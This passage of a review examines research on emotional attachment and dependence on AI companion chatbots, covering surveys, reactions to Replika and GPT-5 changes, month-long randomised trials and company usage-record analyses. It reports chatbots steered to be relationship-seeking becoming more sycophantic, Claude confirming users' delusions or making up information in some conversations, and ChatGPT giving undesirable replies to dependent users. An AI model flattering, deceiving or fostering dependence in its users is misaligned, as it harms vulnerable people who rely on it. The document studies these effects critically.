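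A survey of 504 Chinese adults by Heng and Zhang had a similar result, according to Dashnaw's *Why the Anxiously Attached Fall for Chatbots*. People who feared rejection and abandonment tended to form stronger emotional bonds with AI, especially if they saw it as humanlike. If these surveys are right, seeing a mind in a chatbot may have little effect on secure people but a considerable effect on anxious ones, so an average across all users would tell us little about either group.

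The Replika study that borrowed items from a fast-food scale found higher scores among people who thought Replika was more sentient and warmer. *Human 2.0?* appears to describe the same research and gives a fuller account of its first stage, which used Reddit posts and interviews with 21 users. Two of the main themes from that stage, however, were that AI friends lack sentience and that they can become addictive. People can evidently believe that a companion feels nothing and still find it hard to give up, perhaps because it is always available and agrees with them.

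None of these surveys measures the belief that a chatbot has feelings separately from the impression that it responds well. A good test would do so, leave questions about feeling understood out of its measure of dependence, and measure sleep, work and time with friends independently of what users say about the chatbot.

### When a company changes the chatbot

A sudden change to a popular app shows how people react when they lose a chatbot, whereas surveys rely on people imagining or recalling how they would feel without one. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied two such changes.

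In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Some adult users experienced this as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less flattering than the earlier model many users liked. OpenAI had announced the change in advance.

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit communities about the two products, comparing the 30 days before each change with the 30 days after. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and looked for expressions of loss and references to mental health. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika community and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT community. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Users wrote that their chatbot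 was "gone" or had become "someone else".

The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the changes upset people. But customers complain whenever a company removes a feature they like, so a rise in negative posts alone is weak evidence of attachment. The expressions of personal loss are stronger evidence. To measure how much of the reaction was about a relationship, researchers would need to compare it with the reaction to an equally unpopular change that left the chatbot's personality alone, such as a long outage or a lower message limit.

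The reaction was stronger among Replika users, which fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes another study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. But comparing the two communities helps only a little, because the changes also differed in other ways. Replika's came without warning and removed something specific that people had been using.

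Among the posts about losing a bond, about 20% in the Replika community and 15% in the ChatGPT community also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas notes that these words are not clinical assessments, and that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than most. According to Lakhan, the researchers also ran seven surveys with 1,452 people, some of whom described losing a friend or partner and trying to get the old companion back.

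Smaller studies report similar reactions. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of the companion app Soulmate after it shut down. Users compared the loss to a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed 14 studies of altered or discontinued companions and found frequent accounts of separation distress, depressive symptoms and isolation. They also suggest that the loss can feel worse when other people dismiss it. Users who weren't upset have little reason to volunteer for an interview about grief, so we can't estimate from these studies what share of users react this way.

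### Grief or withdrawal?

*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* interprets the reaction to Replika's change differently. It compares users' grief, anger and distress to withdrawal and suggests that chatbot use can produce patterns similar to behavioural addiction. This is possible, particularly for people who had used erotic role-play compulsively, but grief and withdrawal look much alike in a Reddit post. Someone who writes that they can't stop crying or thinking about what they have lost might be describing either.

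What people do next is more informative. Someone in withdrawal should get relief from anything that provides the same experience, so a Replika user who happily moved to another erotic chatbot would fit withdrawal. The users who tried to rebuild the same companion elsewhere, with its old personality and memories, seem closer to grief, because a grieving person wants the one they lost. Even this isn't decisive, since someone with a compulsion may also prefer the version they are used to.

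Grief at a loss is therefore good evidence of attachment, which is defined partly by separation distress. It is poor evidence of pathology, though, because it doesn't show whether the person had lost control, neglected their work or stopped seeing friends before the change. Lakhan does not consider expected grief, or even efforts to restore a companion, enough to indicate a disorder. Persistent distress well beyond what the loss would explain could still justify a clinical assessment.

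Grief doesn't prove that people saw a mind in the chatbot either. Smith and colleagues point out that people form emotional attachments to sports teams and fictional characters, which can't return their feelings. A Replika user who writes that her companion has become "someone else" may think a conscious being has vanished, or she may miss a familiar voice and a nightly routine.

De Freitas doesn't consider attachment to AI a problem in itself, and thinks it can give people security and make them more resilient. He worries instead that a company's decision can hurt people who are attached. Arthur faces that risk even though nothing is wrong with his attachment. Lakhan suggests that companies test whether advance notice, clear explanations and help with the transition would make such decisions easier to bear, while still letting companies make necessary safety improvements.

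## Experiments that follow users for weeks

Randomised trials that run for weeks can show whether chatbots make people attached or dependent, which one-off surveys can't. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran one such trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano ran another, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a third with OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*.

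| | Kirk and colleagues | Guingrich and Graziano | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,028 UK adults | 183 adults | 981 adults |
| Length | Four weeks | 21 days | 28 days |
| Set task | 5–10 minutes each weekday | At least 10 minutes a day | At least 5 minutes a day |
| Chatbot | Llama 3.1, modified | Replika | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) |
| Assigned at random | Relationship-seeking, topic, memory | Replika or word games | Voice or text, topic |

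### Setting the dose of relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues varied how much a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and gradually confided in the user. A relationship-avoiding one was cold and formal.

Written instructions are an unreliable way to produce such differences, because users can talk a chatbot out of them. The researchers used a steering vector instead. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

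*new activations* = *old activations* + *λv*

Here *v* is the vector and *λ* (lambda) is the dose. To find *v*, the researchers used about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

Each participant got a chatbot with a steering dose of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 is the ordinary model. In a separate test, 297 people rated the chatbot as steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its manner, for instance to act more like a tool, its score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The scores of models following written instructions moved by about four points.

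### A month with a friendlier chatbot

The main comparison is between people given relationship-seeking chatbots (a positive dose) and people given a negative dose. The first group agreed more strongly that they were sad the week's conversations were over, by 6.0 points on a 0–100 scale, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Their belief that AI is actually conscious and has feelings was also 4.9 points higher, although most participants still didn't believe it.

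The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy. The table compares the effects, in points, of relationship-seeking and emotional topics on other outcomes.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking, not avoiding | Emotional topics, not political |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with disclosure | +2.5 | +6.7 |
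| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |
| AI is more friend than tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The reliance measure combined two statements, one about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or advice. Nobody recorded whether the advice was right, so an increase isn't evidence of over-reliance. Comfort with disclosure is an attitude and doesn't show how much people actually disclosed.

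Emotional topics raised reliance and comfort with disclosure about three times as much as relationship-seeking did. The differences also grew over the month, from 7.2 to 10.1 points for reliance and from 4.2 to 9.3 for disclosure. Some of this may come from what the questions asked, because a person who spends a month debating policy with an AI has little reason to want its help with a personal problem and few occasions to share personal thoughts.

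Participants also completed standard questionnaires before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing) and another for social health (loneliness and social contact). The chatbot's relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow, so a month of short conversations with a more relationship-seeking chatbot probably neither helped nor harmed the average person's health much. People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the month.

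People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06 standard deviations, from −0.11 to −0.01), but talking about their feelings may not have harmed them. Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people who talked to one of the chatbots only once. Compared with them, the people who discussed emotional topics for a month were no worse off, while those who discussed politics were a little better off. The researchers therefore suggest that emotional conversations took the place of something more beneficial. But they didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them, so this comparison is only suggestive.

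### Why a moderate dose had the most effect

Attachment didn't keep rising with the dose. It was highest at 0.5 and lower at 1, as were people's ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. To capture this shape, the researchers fitted a curve:

*outcome* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*λ* + *b*₂*λ*² + *b*₃*λ*³

The estimate for *b*₁ was positive, and those for *b*₂ and *b*₃ were negative. Near zero, the *b*₁ term dominates, so making the chatbot a little friendlier increases attachment. As the dose approaches 1, the squared and cubed terms grow large enough to pull the curve down. Kirk and colleagues suggest that excessive displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off, much as robots that look almost human do.

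The trial tested only five doses, so the true peak could be well above or below 0.5. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28. They describe this as closest to 0.5, the dose with the greatest impact, but it is almost as close to 0, the unmodified Llama.

Since liking and attachment peaked at the same dose, a company that adjusted its chatbot to get the best ratings could also maximise attachment without intending to. Early ratings would be especially misleading. In the first conversation, people rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as people found the relationship-seeking chatbots slightly less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. They found both about equally helpful throughout.

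### Wanting without liking

Addiction researchers distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder version of this pattern among their participants.

On average, people found relationship-seeking chatbots less engaging as the weeks passed and felt less understood by them. Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all the chatbots, and slightly faster with the more relationship-seeking ones. But most of this rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations for good rather than just until the next week, so the last week's score isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

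The researchers estimated whether each person's liking (how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot) and wanting (separation distress) rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants. For another 23%, liking fell while wanting rose, which the researchers call a sign of dependency formation.

This profile was more common among people with relationship-seeking chatbots. The paper expresses the difference as a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show the profile:

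*difference in risk* = 1 ÷ 23 = 0.043, or about 4.3 percentage points

That is about 25% of people instead of 21%, by a rough calculation from the reported odds ratio. The evidence for the difference is fairly weak. Its *p*-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. The evidence is stronger (*p* = 0.002) for the combination of a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics, which is closer to how people use companion apps. Compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding chatbot, one more person in every 11 (about 9 percentage points) showed the profile.

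"Harm" is a strong word for this profile. The main classification counts only the direction of each change, so it would include someone whose enjoyment fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly. It would also include Arthur, who is attached to his companion but not dependent on it, if the novelty had worn off but he had grown fonder of the routine. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement fades in healthy human relationships while attachment deepens. They are more concerned that people felt less understood as they became more attached. That concern is reasonable, but the profile doesn't show that anyone lost control or had their life damaged.

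The trial also included a behavioural test. At the end, participants could either finish or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot for no extra pay, and 44% stayed. The rate was highest for moderately relationship-seeking chatbots, but it was also raised for the coldest one, so the average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots was not significant. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. Some people were presumably just being polite, but politeness alone doesn't easily explain that difference.

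### Design changed more than beliefs about minds

Relationship-seeking increased both attachment and belief in AI consciousness, which is consistent with the prediction about minds but doesn't show that the belief caused the attachment. The steering vector also changed the chatbot's warmth, humour and readiness to confide, any of which could make people fond of it whatever they thought about its mind.

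It probably also made the chatbot more sycophantic. In tests of the model, sycophancy scores rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but participants with the friendlier chatbots may still have responded partly to being agreed with. The researchers asked about consciousness only at the end of the trial, so they couldn't tell whether participants saw a mind in the chatbot before becoming attached to it.

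Belief that AI is actually conscious rose steadily with how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, while attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking one. This is some evidence against a simple link between the two. If the belief were the main cause of attachment, people with the most relationship-seeking chatbot should have been the most attached. The belief could still have contributed if something else about that chatbot, such as excessive emotion, put them off.

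The comparison of topics also suggests that other causes matter more, at least for reliance. If relationship-seeking increased reliance only by making AI seem more conscious, each extra point of apparent consciousness would add 2.7 ÷ 11.0 = 0.25 points of reliance. Emotional topics raised apparent consciousness by 5.4 points, which would add 5.4 × 0.25 = 1.3 points of reliance, but they raised reliance by 8.6 points. This calculation assumes that apparent consciousness has the same effect in both comparisons, but the gap is large. A simpler explanation for most of it is that people who discuss their problems with a chatbot find more uses for its advice.

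Repeated use may also have changed what people believed. Among people who had a single session, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on belief in AI consciousness. But they answered the question about a month later, while the others answered straight after their last conversation. The difference might therefore be due to how recently people had talked to the chatbot, not how often.

### Replika compared with word games

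None of those chatbots was compared with using no chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games, such as Wordle and a mini crossword, on the *New York Times* website or app. Of the 183 people who started, 155 finished, with almost equal numbers in each group.

On average, the Replika users did not differ significantly from the players in loneliness, social health or how they thought their daily task had affected their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect only effects of about *d* = 0.45 or larger, so it could have missed a small benefit or harm. The researchers had asked Replika users not to reveal sensitive or identifying information, so the trial can't show how much people would ordinarily disclose. This instruction may also have limited how close users felt to the chatbot.

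The only significant difference was that Replika users reported more desire for company and support than the players on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 out of 5) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49), but not on day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people, but the questions weren't limited to human company, so some participants may have wanted to talk to Replika.

The researchers had expected psychologically vulnerable people to report larger effects on their social lives. They classed 31 of the Replika users as vulnerable, based on loneliness, self-esteem, mental health conditions and similar measures, and found no significant difference between them and the other 47. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. The measure also did not distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones, so the groups could have differed in which kind they experienced.

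Replika was also less habit-forming than the word games. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey (22%) said they had continued using it at some point, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players (62%). Only six people were still using Replika, while 26 were still playing the games. This is evidence that using a companion app for ten minutes a day doesn't become a habit for most people. But people who choose to download Replika may want a companion far more than people assigned to use it in a trial.

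### Testing the mediation in the Replika trial

Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52). These effects were mostly good. The correlation between seeing Replika as humanlike and finding it helpful for those relationships was 0.61 on day 7 and 0.71 on day 21. According to the paper's abstract, the results "may be cause for concern", although participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike tended to be more positive about it.

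But people who found Replika more humanlike did not score significantly higher on an 18-question scale of social health, which covered matters such as friendships, family relationships and belonging to a community. Either the benefits they reported were too small to affect these scores, or they overestimated the benefits.

Guingrich and Graziano then used mediation analysis to test whether anthropomorphism explains why people who want company report larger effects. In this case, *X* is the desire for company on day 1, *M* is anthropomorphism, and *Y* is the size of the reported effect, whether good or bad. The scale for *Y* runs from 0 to 3. Among Replika users, the estimates were:

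- *a* = 0.54. People one point higher in desire for company scored 0.54 points higher on anthropomorphism.
- *b* = 0.30. People one point higher on anthropomorphism reported effects 0.30 points larger, given the same desire for company.
- *ab* = 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.16. This is the indirect effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.33.
- *c′* = 0.13. This is the direct effect, which was not significant.

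Anthropomorphism statistically accounts for 0.16 of the total 0.29 link between wanting company and reporting larger effects, or a little over half.

These figures don't establish a mechanism. The Replika trial randomly assigned people to Replika or word games, but it didn't assign their desire for company, and this analysis compares Replika users only with one another. So neither *a* nor *b* is causal by design, whereas in Ruth's study at least *a* was causal.

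Favourable attitudes to AI could also plausibly explain both the anthropomorphism and the reported effects. A separate analysis in the paper found that people who had such attitudes before the trial tended to anthropomorphise Replika more. They might also be quicker to credit it with improving their social lives. The researchers measured anthropomorphism and the reported effects in the same surveys, so they couldn't tell which came first.

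The results from the word-game players are the best reason for doubt. They rated the games on the same anthropomorphism scale, and their estimate for *b* was 0.31, almost identical to the Replika users'. People who saw Wordle as more humanlike also said that it had affected their relationships more. Some people probably gave stronger answers to every question about their daily task, since seeing a mind in a word game is unlikely to change how anyone gets on with their family.

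This habit probably doesn't explain everything about Replika. Among the players, wanting company was not significantly linked to anthropomorphism (*a* = 0.08), so only the Replika group showed the full chain from wanting company to anthropomorphism to reported effects. By day 21, anthropomorphism and helpfulness were also much more strongly correlated for Replika (0.71) than for the games (0.16). But people who just liked Replika could have rated it highly on both.

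### ChatGPT by text and by voice

A humanlike voice might affect people more than a name or an emoji. To test this, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral, professional voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. They also randomly assigned people to receive a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, receive an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, or choose their own subjects.

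At the end, the researchers measured loneliness, time spent with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences). The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that neither the assigned voice nor the assigned topic significantly affected any of these. The conversations did differ between conditions, so the lack of significant effects wasn't simply because everyone had the same experience.

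The first version, from March 2025, reported several effects. For example, voice users seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, and people assigned personal topics seemed lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. These estimates were doubtful even before the revision, because they adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT each day, which the conditions had affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users.

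Suppose the engaging voice makes everyone talk for two minutes longer each day but has no effect on dependence. Someone who talks for six minutes a day would have typed for only four, so they are less keen than someone who types for six. If keener people tend to be more dependent, comparing people who spent the same amount of time will make the voice seem to protect against dependence. Comparing the randomly assigned groups without adjusting for time avoids this problem.

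Across all participants, those who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and more likely to report problematic use, and they spent less time with people. Guingrich and Graziano point out that these links were small. They are also correlations, since people chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's earlier scores to account for the possibility that heavy users were lonelier to begin with, but this doesn't account for changes during the month. For example, someone whose partner left in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more as a result.

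People who trusted ChatGPT more, or found it more socially attractive, tended to be more dependent on it and to have more problematic use. Of the trial's main results, this comes closest to the prediction about minds, but the two are only loosely related, because a person can trust a chatbot for usually being right, or enjoy its company because it is funny, without thinking that it feels anything. Dependence could also increase trust, as people who need something have a motive to think well of it.

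### Changing who people want to talk to

A later analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found that the assigned topic did affect whom people said they would talk to. Participants were asked before and after the 28 days whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

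| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

After adjustment for starting preferences, the odds of choosing AI afterwards were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. People may have found ChatGPT better at discussing personal matters than they had expected. In the same paper's short experiments, a five-minute conversation about an emotional experience made people think AI was more supportive, including those who would rather have talked to a person.

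Random assignment should have made the three groups similar at the start, but 31.6% of the personal group already wanted to talk to AI about personal issues, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who had enrolled, fewer than 40%. Many of the others missed tasks or surveys, and people who disliked confiding in an AI may have been more likely to drop out if their assigned topics were personal. Adjusting for starting preferences helps, but the groups may have differed in other ways too. The same doubt applies to the trial's null results on loneliness and dependence.

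Shi, Fang and colleagues also used language models to look for 13 behaviours in the conversations. Participants who more often attributed human qualities to ChatGPT were more likely to prefer AI, and less likely to prefer a human, at the end. That fits the prediction, and the measure comes from what people wrote to the chatbot instead of a questionnaire about its mind. But this is a correlation, and almost every other sign of an emotional conversation was linked to the same preferences, including how often people shared problems and how often ChatGPT validated their feelings. Attributing human qualities may just be another sign that someone was having an emotional conversation.

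A shift towards AI also isn't necessarily harmful. After a month of personal conversations, 72% of people said they would still choose a human, and some may have gained an extra source of support. The researchers didn't track whom participants turned to in a difficult moment.

Smaller trials also suggest that a warmer chatbot, or more time with one, can change people's feelings without clearly changing how they live. In a six-week trial of an exercise coach, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people trusted an empathetic version more than a less empathetic one, but the week-by-week changes did not differ significantly between the versions. Eighteen participants didn't finish, so the trial may have missed a real difference. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial by Chandra and others, in which 89 people used popular chatbots for social and emotional conversations.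 The participants became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them. Those who saw the AI as more humanlike tended to be more attached.

Attachment doesn't always grow with use, though. In a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people had seven short conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, an older social chatbot. Over time they liked it less and disclosed less to it, and they didn't come to see it as a friend. Today's chatbots are much better at conversation, so this result may be due more to Mitsuku's limitations than to how people respond to chatbots in general.

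### Attachment without clear harm

A friendlier chatbot increased attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but an expressive voice didn't increase dependence in Fang and colleagues'. One reason may be that the chatbots in the first trial differed more from one another, since some were deliberately cold. Another may be that the first trial measured attachment and the second emotional dependence. Participants in the second trial scored an average of 1.45 out of 5 for dependence after a week of using ChatGPT. The two results are compatible if a few weeks of light use can make people fond of a chatbot without making them need it.

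These three trials are good evidence that a chatbot's design can increase attachment, but much weaker evidence for claim 2, that seeing a mind in the chatbot causes the increase. All three varied the chatbot or the task, and none assigned people different beliefs about the same chatbot. Where they measured anthropomorphism or something like it, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike tended to report more effects on their lives or a stronger preference for AI. I think seeing a mind in a chatbot probably contributes to attachment, but these trials don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

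On claim 3, the trials count against the idea that a few minutes a day with a friendly chatbot makes the average adult lonelier or more distressed within a month, but they can't rule out serious harm to a few people. In the largest trial, about 800 people had a relationship-seeking chatbot. If it seriously harmed one user in 500 over a month, only one or two of them would have been affected. Even if those users' emotional health fell by two standard deviations each, the group's average would fall by 0.004 standard deviations, far too little to detect. Participants also received weekly educational material and could report harm during any conversation, protections that ordinary users may not have.

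The trials are even less informative about heavy use, such as talking to a companion for four hours every night. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

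## Dependence and attachment in usage records

Trials in which people use a chatbot lightly don't show what happens to people who talk to one for hours. Companies hold records of those longer conversations, and since 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have published several analyses of them. Outside researchers have studied smaller sets of donated chats, and some could also ask the donors about their lives.

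### How companies classify chats that nobody reads

Both companies use language models to read the conversations. A model gets a conversation and a question about it, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey", and the company keeps only the answer. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used 25 such classifiers on OpenAI's records. Five broad ones first checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. The other 20 checked for specific signs, such as expressions of affection, but only in conversations that a relevant broad classifier had flagged. This saves computation, but the specific classifiers can't detect signs in conversations that the broad ones miss.

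Anthropic's tool, Clio, also produces descriptions, using a model to summarise each conversation, software to group similar summaries, and a model to describe each group without identifying details. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from about a week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest.

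Researchers check a classifier by labelling some conversations themselves and comparing the results. They need conversations they are allowed to read, such as those users submitted as feedback. For Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), three people labelled 100 feedback conversations. Claude agreed with them about the type of emotional conversation 84% of the time, according to the *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025).

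Some measures of agreement are easy to score well on. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of their model's ratings were within one level of a human's, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. But a model that rated everything "mild" would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The real model surely did better than that, but this figure doesn't measure how much better.

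Even an accurate classifier can greatly overstate how common a rare problem is. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations show real dependence. A classifier finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags 4,995 (0.5%) of the other 999,000. A company using this classifier would report a rate of 0.59% when the true rate is 0.1%, and only 15% of the flagged conversations would be real cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a similar warning about its own figures, comparing them to tests for rare diseases.

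### Attachment and reliance among Claude users

Sharma and colleagues had Claude rate attachment, reliance and "authority projection" (treating the AI as an authority whose judgement outranks one's own). The table summarises their scales, leaving out the lowest level, "none".

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Pleasant routines, with independent self-worth | Strong bond that substitutes for other relationships | Sense of self bound up with the AI |
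| Reliance and dependency | Habitual checking, or discomfort without AI | Difficulty functioning and distress without AI | Unable to function without AI |
| Authority projection | Defers to AI as the expert in some areas | Regularly ranks AI's judgement above their own | Submits to AI as a sovereign or divine authority |

These scales separate attachment from reliance, which many questionnaires mix up. Arthur, the widower who enjoys a nightly chat with his companion, would probably count as mildly attached and not reliant. Leila, who can't stop asking ChatGPT medical questions, would probably show no attachment but at least moderate reliance. However, the classifier rates only one conversation at a time, so its ratings wouldn't reflect that Arthur plays cards on Thursdays, or that Leila has deleted the app four times, unless they mentioned it in that conversation.

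Severe attachment, reliance and authority projection each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The paper's group descriptions combine moderate and severe cases, drawing on 4,150 conversations for attachment and 3,850 for reliance. If those are all the flagged conversations, the rates are about 1 in 360 and 1 in 390. Authority projection was rarer, with 539 conversations. Some of those were misclassified, because the users had made Claude call them "Master" rather than calling Claude that.

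These rates cover all use of Claude, about 40% of which is software development. They would presumably be much higher among people who come to it for company. Users in the attachment conversations most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner, and the vast majority were attached to Claude itself rather than to a character they had invented. In about a quarter of the reliance conversations, users had no other support or had rejected it. Most of the others had some support from people, and Claude filled the gaps.

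### Does attachment go with harm?

Sharma and colleagues mainly studied whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. The potential to distort beliefs, which they called "reality distortion potential", was severe in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300), for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information.

They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users had done something that didn't reflect their own values. Many of these users had sent someone a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

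Among conversations with at least moderate potential for such distortion, signs of actual harm were more common when the user's attachment was more severe. Attachment and authority projection were more strongly linked to actual harm than reliance or vulnerability were. This is some of the best evidence that attachment and harm occur together in ordinary use, and it fits the idea that attached people defer to a chatbot.

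But there are other explanations. Someone who is attached to Claude is more likely to come back and describe how someone reacted to a message, which makes harm easier to detect. Long conversations give the classifier more chances to find both attachment and harm. And a person going through a painful separation might become attached to Claude and send messages they regret, without the attachment causing the regret.

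Approval ratings are a poor guide to these harms. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell well below average only in conversations where users had acted against their values, and often regretted it.

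The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, people had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started leaving ratings.

### A small group of emotional users

Phang and colleagues studied users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They tracked anyone who ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on any day of the study, and compared these people with randomly chosen voice users. The heavy users had more emotional conversations. Some signs of this, such as ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name, were more than twice as common among them.

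But most heavy users rarely had emotional conversations either. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, a typical classifier flagged fewer than 1% of most people's conversations, if any. It regularly flagged conversations only for the top tenth of these users, and for a few it flagged more than half. An average over all users, or even all heavy users, would therefore reveal little about the people most likely to be dependent.

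The researchers studied heavy users because they expected emotional use to be concentrated among them. They would probably have excluded someone who speaks to ChatGPT for only ten minutes a day but can't get to sleep without it.

Over the three months of the study, the share of emotional conversations stayed level or fell for most heavy users and rose for a small group. If dependence usually deepened with use, a rise should have been more common. But the study began after many of these people had started using ChatGPT, so it could have missed an earlier rise.

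In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimate of emotional reliance among all ChatGPT users. About 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". The classification is meant to identify concerning use, such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is closer to emotional dependence than to attachment in general. The figures include some false positives, which OpenAI accepted in order to miss fewer real cases.

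In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that an update had made ChatGPT give about 80% fewer undesirable replies to people who seemed dependent on it. This doesn't show that fewer people are dependent.

In Anthropic's 2025 study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025, 2.9% were "affective", meaning that people used Claude for emotional or personal needs, such as relationship advice, coaching or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all the conversations. Some long conversations that began as counselling or coaching turned into companionship.

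People's language became slightly more positive as these conversations went on, and few conversations became sharply more negative. This is mildly reassuring, but it may not mean that people felt better, since they often begin by describing a problem and then discuss it more calmly. Anthropic didn't follow individual users and said it had not studied whether the conversations led to dependence.

Another Anthropic analysis, of a million conversations, found that about 6% sought personal advice, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* This doesn't mean that emotional use has doubled, because more than half of the advice conversations were about health or careers, and someone who asks whether to accept a job offer may not want emotional support.

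### From rates to numbers of people

Neither a rate per conversation nor a rate per weekly user shows directly how many people have a problem. For a rate per conversation, the calculation is:

*people affected* = *conversations* × *rate* ÷ *flagged conversations per affected person*

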